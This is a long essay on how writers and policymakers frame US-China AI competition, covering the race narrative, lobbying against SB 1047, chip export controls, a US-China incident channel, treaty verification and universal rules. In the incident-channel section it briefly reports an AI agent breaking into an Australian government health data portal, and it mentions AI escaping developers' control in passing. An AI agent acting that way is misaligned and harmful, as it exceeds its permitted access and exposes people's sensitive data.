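There is good reason to name companies and local governments when they are the ones acting. The Institute for Security and Technology's *How China Builds AI Power* reports on a panel whose starting premise was that AI in China develops through competition among firms, localities and laboratories, not central planning. But a company's name can also mislead readers who assume the company is as independent as an American one. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and Beijing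 made Meta undo its purchase of Manus. So "DeepSeek" is the right subject for a sentence about a model release, but a sentence about who could access DeepSeek's data should also mention the state.

Describing a type of actor instead of naming one works best when several actors fit the description, or soon could. If only one fits, readers will guess who it is and may wonder why the writer avoided the name. The writer can keep the rule general and still name an example, as in "developers that release very capable weights, at present mainly Chinese companies such as Moonshot".

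Metaphors need the same care. "Race" implies a single winner, and "arms race" also implies that AI is mainly a weapon. The Bennett School's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) collects essays on the limits of the arms-race metaphor. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews the arguments for and against comparing the present rivalry with the one between America and the Soviet Union. It is plainer to say what the parties are competing for. "American and Chinese companies are competing for customers in south-east Asia" is more informative than any of these metaphors, and the writer can check whether it is true.

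### How the race narrative spread

Much of the best history of the race narrative comes from one group. In April 2026 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors released *When the Chips Are Down*, a paper on technology companies as power brokers between the United States and China. One co-author edits Transformer, and another wrote Transformer's article on the subject, which draws heavily on the paper.

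Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has also backed the research organisations CSET and RAND. It funded a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies, and once gave OpenAI $30 million. To its credit, Transformer discloses this and names the grantees, but readers can't tell whether it would have been more critical of them with a different funder.

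The narrative took hold in 2017, after the State Council published its AI plan. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS ran a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that treated the contest as at least as important as the space race. In 2018, senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about how Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had misused Facebook users' data. He warned that America would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition. Two years earlier, he had been trying to win over the Chinese government and had gone jogging in Tiananmen Square as part of that effort.

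Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned as early as 2018 about the risks of describing AI development as a race. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) repeated their warning and argued that a race, whether real or "a mere narrative", makes safety precautions and dialogue between research groups less likely. These warnings did little to slow the spread of the race narrative.

Defence companies used competition with China to argue for a larger military role for AI. Alex Karp, head of the data-analysis company Palantir, said that either America or its adversaries China and Russia would own AI. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth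 $249 million. Both companies benefited, although the Pentagon had its own reasons to buy AI and might have spent much of the money anyway.

Export controls had closer ties to existential-risk research. In 2021 a government commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said that China's plans "should concern all Americans" and recommended tighter controls on chip-making equipment. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and equipment in October 2022. *WIRED* traced the key work to several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

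After the release of ChatGPT, senior officials grew more worried about AGI. Three ideas became popular in Washington: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate permanently. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every private conversation with Biden's senior team came back to China. Existential-risk researchers had discussed all three ideas long before ministers and generals did, so researchers who now criticise the narrative are partly criticising their own colleagues.

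### The campaign against SB 1047

Technology companies had used China as an argument against regulation for years. According to the AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0*, this was one of the main arguments against a federal data protection law, a 2022 package of competition bills and an AI accountability bill. The best-known case came in 2024, when California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have made developers test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them.

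Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with large holdings in AI, paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". Opponents also claimed the bill could send start-up founders to jail over innocent paperwork mistakes. The Nation (2024) found some of the industry's claims blatantly misleading and noted that none of the major AI companies supported the bill.

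Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. In his veto message, he mainly objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. The warnings about China may still have influenced him or the legislators, but his stated reasons don't show it. A year later he signed a weaker law on frontier models, which now requires developers to report critical safety incidents. The campaign is good evidence of how companies used the narrative, but we can't infer much from it about the narrative's effect.

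AI companies and lobbying groups invoked China more often after Donald Trump returned to office. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". OpenAI's comments on Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. They also contrasted American AI with "CCP-built" AI, although private companies built the best-known Chinese models. A Meta-funded pressure group ran advertisements about the AI race with China. A political fund with money from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that it says would help China gain superiority in AI.

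Yet companies use the arms-race narrative to support opposing policies. Anthropic argues America needs tighter chip controls to stay ahead. Nvidia, which loses sales to those controls, says America wins by selling its technology everywhere. For this reason, AI Now Institute calls the arms-race argument a double-edged sword for the industry. An official who hears that a policy is necessary "to beat China" has learned almost nothing from that about whether it would work.

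### Sincere speakers and interested ones

Transformer doesn't attribute everything to lobbying, and accepts that some advocates sincerely believe what they say and have legitimate concerns. A claim can be true even if the person making it profits from it. Matheny's work on existential risk came before the policy, and people who thought AGI might end human control had an obvious reason to care who built it.

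Soon after arguing in his essay *Situational Awareness* that America needed chips, energy and data centres, Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invested in them. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites' Impunity* (2026) reported that the fund, by then worth $45 billion, collapsed in July 2026. While the fund was growing, his profits were a reason to read the essay carefully. But we can't infer from his profits or the fund's collapse what the Chinese Communist Party would do with superintelligence.

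The same applies to critics of the narrative. When Paul Triolo wrote *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an attack on American policy in The Cairo Review, he worked for a consultancy that advises companies on China. Graylin also criticises the narrative in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, but he grants that the competition and the risks are real. This makes his criticism more persuasive, because it shows that he doesn't reject everything the other side believes.

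Motives are hard to establish, so it is more useful to look at how directly a requested policy addresses the danger. If a Chinese lead in AI would be dangerous, restricting chips responds to that danger fairly directly, whether or not it works. A looser copyright law might also help by giving American developers more data, but the connection is weaker and OpenAI would benefit greatly. Officials should ask for more evidence before accepting China as a reason when the connection is weaker and the requester stands to gain more.

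People can also use race language without opposing safeguards. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the arms-race framing has led America to sacrifice regulation at home, and it collects examples from both parties. One is Joe Biden's farewell address, in which he said that America, not China, must lead the world in AI but also warned of new threats "unless safeguards are in place". Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's blunter version, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", from September 2026.

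### What surveys can tell about rivalry language

Many critics assume that talk of a race makes the public less willing to accept safety rules or cooperation with China. The cleanest test would be to show two randomly chosen groups the same safety bill, with a sentence about China added for only one group. If about half of people support the bill, each group would need roughly 1,600 people for a good chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference, and almost 10,000 for a two-point difference. A small poll that finds no effect therefore can't rule out an effect large enough to decide a close vote.

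Two recent studies are relevant to the question but don't answer it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which people chose between invented policies whose features varied at random, to estimate how much each feature mattered. On average, respondents preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones. Respondents in China also tended to prefer safety, but the result wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.072, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least this large about 7% of the time).

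Overall support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. This makes it harder to claim that the Chinese or American public wants AI developed quickly regardless of the consequences. But the experiment varied the features of regulations, not warnings about a rival, and people who like international rules in general may like them less once they hear that China would gain.

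*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about six military uses of AI. It tested whether support depended more on general attitudes to AI, opposition to machines that kill, or views of foreign policy. People who saw AI as beneficial were much more supportive and, unexpectedly, so were people who saw it as risky. They may want their own army to have any technology that frightens them. If so, a warning about dangerous AI could increase support for military AI even if it never mentioned China. Other explanations are possible, because the survey only measured existing opinions and didn't try to change them.

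A writer who wants to avoid race language can argue that it is inaccurate. She shouldn't claim that a particular phrase reduces support for safety laws by a known amount unless she can cite an experiment that measured the effect.

### Safety advocates and people of Chinese origin

Race language can make it harder for people in either country to argue for caution. Sacks was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in July 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan, which opens with the claim that America is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. At a meeting there, a Chinese participant said that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, which Transformer heard second-hand. But the effect is plausible, because an official who proposes slowing down has to explain why China should do so while its rival announces that it is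 speeding up.

In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for more international cooperation on AI at a panel with two Chinese scientists, and conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. The head of a Meta-funded pressure group said that lawmakers who asked for more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. The propaganda accusation needs evidence that the campaign exists and that it influenced the person accused, and agreeing with a Chinese scientist about the risk of losing control of AI is not evidence of either.

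Harm to people of Chinese origin is easier to document. In 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative against economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. Some of its cases against academics concerned undisclosed links to Chinese institutions. The department ended the programme in 2022, and the official in charge said that grouping cases under that name had helped create a perception that the department held people with ties to China to a different standard. The department could have named the programme after the crimes it targeted and still brought the same well-founded cases.

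In 2023, Yu Xie and colleagues reported a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. About 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 42% were afraid to conduct research. An association of Asian American scholars ran the survey, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. Prosecutions probably frightened them far more than language did, but language may have contributed. Many of the leading AI researchers in American laboratories come from China, so a writer who treats being Chinese as grounds for suspicion also insults some of the people America's lead depends on.

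Writers can avoid much of this without weakening their argument. They can leave out a researcher's birthplace when reporting her results, though it is relevant to a story about travel restrictions. If a few dozen party leaders made a decision, writers should attribute it to those leaders rather than to "the Chinese".

### Saying less than the evidence supports

Some writers make the opposite mistake and soften true criticism of China. They may want a visa, a place at a dialogue or continued access to a laboratory, or they may want to protect Chinese colleagues. Sheena Greitens and Rory Truex surveyed more than 500 scholars of China in 2018. About 9% said the authorities had called them in for an interview in the previous ten years, and 5% reported trouble getting a visa. Nearly 70% thought self-censorship was a problem in their field. Direct punishment seems much rarer than worry about it,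 which is how a government can influence many writers by acting against a few.

Publishers face this pressure too. In 2017 Cambridge University Press blocked access within China to about 300 articles from its journal *The China Quarterly* at the request of a Chinese import agency, then restored them a few days later after academics protested. Giving in to such requests affects the available evidence as well as the author, because readers who see only the remaining articles may think that scholars have found little to criticise.

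Existential-risk researchers have a respectable reason to be tactful, since they think cooperation with China could prevent a catastrophe. At a Track 2 meeting on safety tests, it may be sensible not to raise Xinjiang, because the participants can't change policy there and the meeting has another purpose. But an author who left Xinjiang out of a published assessment of how the party would use superintelligence, in order to protect the next meeting, would mislead everyone who relied on the assessment.

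Protecting a person is also different from protecting a government or a company. Suppose an engineer in Beijing tells a foreign researcher that her company skipped a safety test. The researcher can publish the claim without the details that would identify her. If that is still too dangerous, he should leave the claim out, but then he can't say in the same paper that the company has no safety problems.

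For the same reason, silence from China is hard to interpret. A safety expert in Beijing who criticises DeepSeek's safeguards but never mentions censorship may be staying within the law, so it would be a mistake to cite the omission as approval. His technical findings can still be excellent. An American researcher who depends on a company for money or early access to its models may also hold back, though he usually risks much less.

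Naming the right actor also makes justified criticism stronger. A writer who says "China oppresses minorities" can be accused of disliking a whole country. That accusation is much harder to make if the writer says "The Communist Party's leadership in Xinjiang detained Uyghurs on a mass scale", because this specifies who did what to whom.

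## Choosing between bilateral and wider governance

A rule has to specify who must obey it. A government worried about frontier AI can restrict China, bargain with it, join an agreement among a few capable states, or press for rules that bind every country. These approaches depend on different beliefs about China, and pursuing one can interfere with another. In November 2026, the United States tightened its chip controls three days before Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, where they discussed keeping AI under human control.

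### Measures aimed at China

Chip export controls are the main example. To support them, an analyst has to believe that the most advanced AI would be more dangerous in China's hands than in others', that Chinese developers can't get enough computing power without American technology, and that slowing those developers is worth whatever Beijing does in response. Triolo's essay in The Cairo Review traces the controls partly to AI safety researchers who wanted to limit computing power so that nobody could misuse advanced AI. He writes that the worry about misuse only came to focus on China around 2021 and 2022.

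| Date | Change in American policy | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for exporting the most advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | New limits that cover the chips Nvidia had designed to fit under the old ones | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and on more equipment | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the government never enforced | Tighter on paper |
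| April 2025 | Block on Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China | Tighter |
| August 2025 | H20 sales allowed again, in return for 15% of the revenue | Looser |
| January 2026 | Licences possible for the stronger H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | Tighter |

The January 2026 rule that loosened chip export controls (Federal Register, 2026) lets a seller ship at most half as many chips of a given type to China and Macau as it ships to customers in the United States. That cap is generous, since China has only about a fifth as much identified AI computing power as the United States. The buyer must also check who the remote users of the chips are, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment. So far Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent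 in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The November rule deals with rented chips. An October 2023 rule barred exporters from sending advanced chips abroad "for" a company headquartered in China, but it didn't make clear whether renting out time on a chip counted. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (The National Law Review, 2026) explains that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the export control agency, now claims that such rentals have been illegal since 2023, which surprised many companies that had relied on its silence.

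A data centre now needs a licence to give Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and 40% of that is useful work, 750 chips would take about five months to match Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train Kimi K2 Thinking, and more than 50 years to match its estimate for Grok 4. The threshold therefore leaves room for the kind of training that Chinese developers have done well at, but makes the largest runs very difficult.

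The rule covers companies from 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. But China is the only one of the four with developers near the frontier, so for frontier training the rule affects almost the same companies as one that named only China.

American officials have also discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, reports a Chinese laboratory's suggestion that Congress could make it illegal to download and deploy them. That might deter American businesses, but it would do little to deter a criminal who wanted a model for a cyberattack.

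### Whether the controls slowed Chinese AI

The obvious test of the chip controls, comparing the gap between American and Chinese models before and after they began, lacks a useful baseline. The controls began less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Epoch AI's average gap of seven months covers only the years since 2023. Chinese companies could also legally buy slightly weakened chips until October 2023, so the controls did not take full effect until long after they were first announced.

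DeepSeek's experience suggests the chip shortage is real. In 2024 its founder named the chip ban as his main problem. The following year the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei chips, failed to complete the run, and gone back to Nvidia's.

China also gets advanced chips despite the controls. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Singh also repeats an unconfirmed social media claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies built their latest models with Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. Rented chips are probably a larger source than smuggled ones. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expects them to supply a quarter of China's AI computing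 power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

A rough calculation shows what closing that source might achieve. Suppose China loses a fraction *f* of its computing power, and the power needed for a frontier model grows *g* times a year. If the largest training runs shrink in proportion, the delay in years is:

ln(1 / (1 − *f*)) / ln(*g*)

If computing power grows fourfold a year, losing a quarter of its supply would set China back by about two and a half months, and losing a third by about three and a half. The delay would not keep growing unless China's supply also grew more slowly afterwards.

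By the same formula, a country with a fifth of America's computing power should be about 14 months behind. Most measurements put Chinese models only six to eight months behind. Chinese developers may be making up the difference through efficiency, published research and copying from American models, or they may concentrate more of their chips on a few large training runs. The controls have probably delayed Chinese developers by some months, but nobody has shown that the delay is much longer.

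### Time for safety or a push towards self-reliance

A delay of a few months reduces the risk of losing control of AI only if American developers use the time to be more careful. But Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If developers have to keep all of their lead for that purpose, they can't give some of it up for safety.

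Triolo argues that the controls have backfired. He estimates that they have cost chip companies hundreds of billions of dollars, and notes that China retaliated by restricting critical minerals. He also fears that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, where the chips are made.

The controls only partly explain China's push for self-reliance in chips. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014 and made self-sufficiency official policy in 2015, long before the controls of 2022. The controls added to that push by giving Chinese chip makers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. DeepSeek now plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei chips in 2027, according to Singh, although other large Chinese companies still depend on Nvidia's software.

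Loosening the controls does not seem to have reversed this. The United States offered the H200, but few orders came. By 2026 Beijing had seen how quickly American policy could change, so it had less reason to become dependent on American chips again. In 2022 it was still reasonable to call the controls an experiment that Washington could end if it went badly.

Triolo also writes that American policy has blocked progress on international AI safety and will continue to do so, which is too strong. The controls may have made talks between the United States and China less ambitious, but they didn't stop them. China signed an international declaration on AI risk a year after the first controls, and it held talks on AI with the United States in 2024 and again in 2026. Xi met Trump three days after the rule on rented chips came out.

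### A US-China agreement

A bilateral agreement requires Chinese and American leaders to fear some of the same outcomes and to be able to make their own countries' companies comply, but it does not require Beijing to have good intentions.

The first attempts at bilateral AI governance were small. American and Chinese officials held one meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

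Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September. The meetings produced new bodies for trade and investment and an agreement to communicate better about AI risks (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). On 25 September, the White House specified that the AI agreement would include a channel for warnings about serious incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI.

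The dialogue's title doesn't show that the two governments are discussing AI far more capable than any human. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and the White House said Xi had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). American officials now use the term for AI in general, including today's chips.

In November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). At a later gathering in Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control. Trump said there that AI needed careful management but rejected "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence',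 Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

Bessent described the main result in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and later said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not. Either would go beyond the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons if both governments put it in writing and explained it. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" but doesn't list any, so analysts should wait for an official text before relying on that phrase. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

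The incident channel has no publicly agreed trigger. The White House's September announcement gave no starting date and did not define an incident, and on 19 November the two governments still had to settle the details, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggest several triggers. Triolo would include an AI agent that breaks into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, thinks both leaders should be told quickly about an incident involving nuclear command systems.

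A government can only warn the other side about incidents it has heard of. Triolo points out that both countries would first need to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents to domestic authorities. California's reporting rule still has no federal equivalent, and China's covers cybersecurity rather than AI. An early version of the channel could go unused in an emergency because neither government knew enough to warn the other.

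A bilateral channel also depends on both governments being willing to use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing had suspended several military talks the previous August over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. A channel run by technical staff might be more likely than one between ministers to keep working through such a dispute, especially if both sides could use it without revealing how their AI models work.

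A bilateral channel also excludes all other countries. VOA mentions an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government health data portal. A US-China channel would not have warned Australia.

### Checking that promises are kept

Countries that agree to warn each other need little inspection, because one that breaks the agreement mainly loses credibility. They need much more if they agree to limit AI development, because a country could gain a great deal by cheating.

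Large training runs are the easiest activity to check. Inspectors can count chips, visit data centres, compare electricity use with declared work and protect people who report violations. In a 2023 paper, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep records of the run, and inspectors could test whether the snapshots matched them. A separate system would track chips from the factory so that nobody could build a large secret cluster.

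That tracking would have to be accurate enough to detect about 8,000 hidden chips. Suppose two countries agree to limit training runs to 10²⁶ operations. A chip capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, used at 40% of that speed, performs about 1.3 × 10²² operations a year, so about 8,000 of them could break the limit within a year. They would use roughly 11 megawatts, far less than the largest AI data centres, so a search for unexplained electricity demand could miss them. If the middle estimate is right, smugglers moved about 17 times that many chips into China in 2024.

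Beijing would have the same worry. The United States has many more chips, so 8,000 would be a smaller fraction of its total and easier to overlook. Inspectors would need access to both countries' data centres, and American companies might resist this as strongly as Chinese ones.

The inspection equipment also has to be trustworthy. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that its H20 chips might contain a way to track or disable them. The Chinese government would probably not accept monitoring built into an American company's chips unless its own engineers could examine the design. Rendall and colleagues note that AGI could help monitor arms control agreements, though countries would first need to trust it.

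The promise to keep humans involved in military decisions is much harder to verify. An officer who has three seconds to approve a machine's recommendation counts as involved, and an inspector couldn't tell from a weapon's hardware how much time its software will give the officer. The promise can still make military planners more cautious, but neither side should base its safety on the other keeping it.

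### Agreements among a few capable states

A small agreement can include China or leave it out, but the two choices rest on opposite assumptions about how far China is behind. A group of democracies that shares tests and secures its own laboratories can work without it as long as the members are well ahead of China. A group that aims to stop every country from building something dangerous has to include China, because it is the most capable country outside the democracies.

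Governments have tried both wider and narrower cooperation on AI, including China in a joint statement of the risks but not in the practical work that followed. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union, including China and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. They recognised that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration was not binding and did not provide for inspections. A smaller group, without China, then agreed on government testing of new models. China was also not part of the international network of AI safety institutes that started a year later.

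Any such group would need members that don't build frontier models. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) considers what these "middle powers", including most of Europe, Japan, India and Canada, could do. If Washington and Beijing treat AI mainly as a weapon, the middle powers will probably have to choose a patron and prove they can guard its secrets. If the two compete mainly for sales, a country with something useful to sell can deal with both. The hardest case is one where the US restricts access to its frontier models while Chinese models are cheap, because a country that chose the cheap models could later lack access to abilities it badly needed.

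A few middle powers have more influence than the article suggests when it concludes that such countries don't control computing power, model weights or access to advanced systems. A Dutch company makes the machines that print advanced chips, and South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory. Washington already needs help from other countries with its export controls. Triolo writes that the first American controls drew Japan and the Netherlands into the contest against their will. The November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. Inspectors could use the same information to verify an agreement that also restricted American companies.

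In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, drafted a much stricter treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped work towards superintelligence until it was safe to continue. The draft would limit training runs to 10²⁴ operations and monitor any group of more than about 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The chip threshold is so low because about 80 hidden chips could reach 10²⁴ operations in a year, whereas 16 would need about five years. Inspectors would have to find rooms full of chips as well as large data centres, and the coalition would have to stop countries outside it from building their own superintelligence.

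The draft makes China a co-leader. This is realistic given who has the chips, but it gives two governments great power over everyone else. Other countries would have good reason to ask for a vote and a share of the benefits, and Russia might see the coalition as a threat.

### Universal rules

Universal rules require the fewest assumptions about China, because they treat it as one country among nearly 200. They make most sense if dangerous AI will eventually be cheap enough for many countries or companies to build. But they still depend on China and the United States joining, since rules that bind everyone except the two leading countries would leave out nearly all of today's frontier AI development.

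China presents itself as the supporter of this approach. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, probably to be based in Shanghai. The proposal emphasised access to AI for poorer countries and common rules, but included little on inspecting the most capable models. Xi said in Shanghai a year later that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". The Daily Jagran also reports that he has offered the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies, an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform.

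Trump's words in Shenzhen reflected a lasting US position. In September 2025 his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the United Nations that the United States rejected central control of AI by international bodies. Anyone who calls China the obstacle to global AI rules has to account for this. But Beijing can easily support an organisation in Shanghai, because it would gain influence without having to open its laboratories. Willingness to accept inspectors would be a better test of either government's seriousness.

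In *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes another route. When AI is about to start improving itself very rapidly, the United States would pause for a month and call an international convention to draft treaties on the problems that superintelligence would bring. China would be one of the invited countries, although any treaty would mean little without its signature.

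The plan's advantage is that governments might agree in an emergency to things they would reject today. Its weakness is verification, because a month might be long enough to write a treaty but not to count the world's chips or train inspectors. Countries would need to start on those tasks years earlier. China would also have to believe that American laboratories had stopped. If it didn't, Chinese developers could use the month to catch up, and American companies would expect them to.

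Earlier weapons treaties show why checking compliance matters more than the number of signatories. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union expanded its secret programme after signing. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors and 193 members. Syria still used chemical weapons after joining in 2013, but the inspectors' work helped to expose this.

### "What about China?"

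People who oppose domestic safety rules often ask what happens if America slows down and China doesn't. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and supporters warned that without it America could lose to China. The Senate removed the ban 99 to 1. The question is reasonable to ask about any rule that binds only one side, though it is sometimes a lobbying tactic.

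The answer depends on what a rule does to the pace of development. Suppose the American lead is seven months and Chinese developers go on at full speed. A safety test that delays each release by a month, without slowing work on the next model, reduces the lead to six months and leaves it there. A rule that slows all American progress does more damage over time:

| Reduction in American pace | Lead after two years |
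|---|---|
| None | 7 months |
| 5% | 5.8 months |
| 10% | 4.6 months |
| 30% | About zero |

The objection is therefore weak against a month of testing but strong against a long pause by one country. The table probably overstates the loss, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would progress more slowly if those models came later. Chinese companies must assess and register public chatbots before release, yet they have stayed within about seven months of the frontier. Those checks mostly concern content and may add little burden, but they show that a country can require approval before launch and remain competitive.

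In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues against giving up safety rules to beat a rival. He says this makes sense only if the resulting lead will last, the rules slow developers down, and the extra speed makes the country safer overall, and he rejects all three assumptions.

He argues against a lasting lead by citing the performance gap between American and Chinese models, which fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. This isn't very convincing, because a percentage gap can understate how many months Chinese models are behind. On the second assumption, he notes that clear rules can attract investment, and credits environmental standards with creating the car makers Tesla and BYD. Both companies also benefited from large subsidies, and a rule that helped car makers might not help AI developers. Supporters of safety rules should admit that some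 will cause delays.

Abiri is most persuasive on the third assumption. If an American model helps a terrorist make a pathogen or escapes its developer's control, America's lead over China does not reduce the harm. Weak security at an American laboratory could even end that lead by letting spies steal the model. A domestic rule against these dangers can be worthwhile even if China never copies it. A rule whose only benefit comes from slowing the whole world down is harder to justify and should normally wait for an agreement.

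Governments can also write domestic rules that cover Chinese companies. The European Union applies its AI law to any company that offers a model there, wherever the company is based. The law doesn't cover a model that a Chinese company uses only inside China, but it prevents a careless foreign competitor from gaining customers by avoiding the rules.

### Matching assumptions to designs

| If the analyst believes that ... | The design that fits | What she still has to solve |
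|---|---|---|
| A Chinese lead would be much worse than an American one, and Chinese developers depend on American chips | Measures aimed at China | Smuggling, rented chips, retaliation, and whether American developers will spend the extra time on safety |
| Both governments fear accidents and can control their companies, but don't trust each other | A US-China agreement, starting with incident warnings | Reporting duties at home, inspections for any limit on training, and countries left outside |
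| A few countries control the frontier and its supplies | An agreement among capable states, with China inside if it limits development | Votes and benefits for middle powers, and fear among excluded nuclear states |
| Many countries or companies will eventually be able to build dangerous AI | Universal rules | American opposition, Chinese acceptance of inspectors, and slow negotiations |
| Most of the danger comes from developers in her own country | Domestic rules, whatever China does | The cost in speed, and foreign models available at home |
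| Nobody knows what Beijing wants | Domestic rules and an incident channel, while building the means to inspect | When to move to stricter limits, and what evidence would justify them |

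## Deciding how much research and funding to direct at China

Several of these designs depend on things that few people outside China study, such as whether Chinese regulators could make companies obey a limit on AI training. A foundation could pay for more people to study them, but it could also spend the money on pandemic defences or AI safety methods that would help in any country, so China's importance alone doesn't justify a China programme.

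For some risks, China clearly meets the criterion of scale used in global-priorities research, since perhaps half of the danger of a great-power war involves China. The other usual criteria, neglect and tractability (how far extra effort would help), are harder to judge.

### How neglected China is

In 2018 the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours added "China specialists" to its list of priority careers. Todd and Tse (2018), in *Improving Sino-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks and other key problems*, explained that China was becoming more important to problems such as biosecurity and nuclear security. Few people in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most useful ways to help others, knew much about the country. Todd (2018), in *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, recommended training specialists rather than doing broad outreach in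 China, which he thought carried significant risks.

The advice has since narrowed to AI. By 2022, when 80,000 Hours published *China-related AI safety and governance paths*, more people were exploring the area, so it was already less neglected. In its current advice, *China-related AI safety and governance*, the charity considers this work likely to be among the most promising China-related careers, a judgment that doesn't compare it with careers elsewhere. The charity also has a category for specialists in emerging global powers, which isn't limited to China.

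Schneider and Prasad made the fullest case that research on China is neglected in their 2022 post on a US-China war. They estimated that only about 700 people in the United States, outside the government, researched China for a living. This figure is rough, since the think-tank staff, academics and military researchers they list add up to about 440, and elsewhere in the post 700 seems to cover researchers worldwide outside China. They warned that some of their numbers could be wrong by a factor of two.

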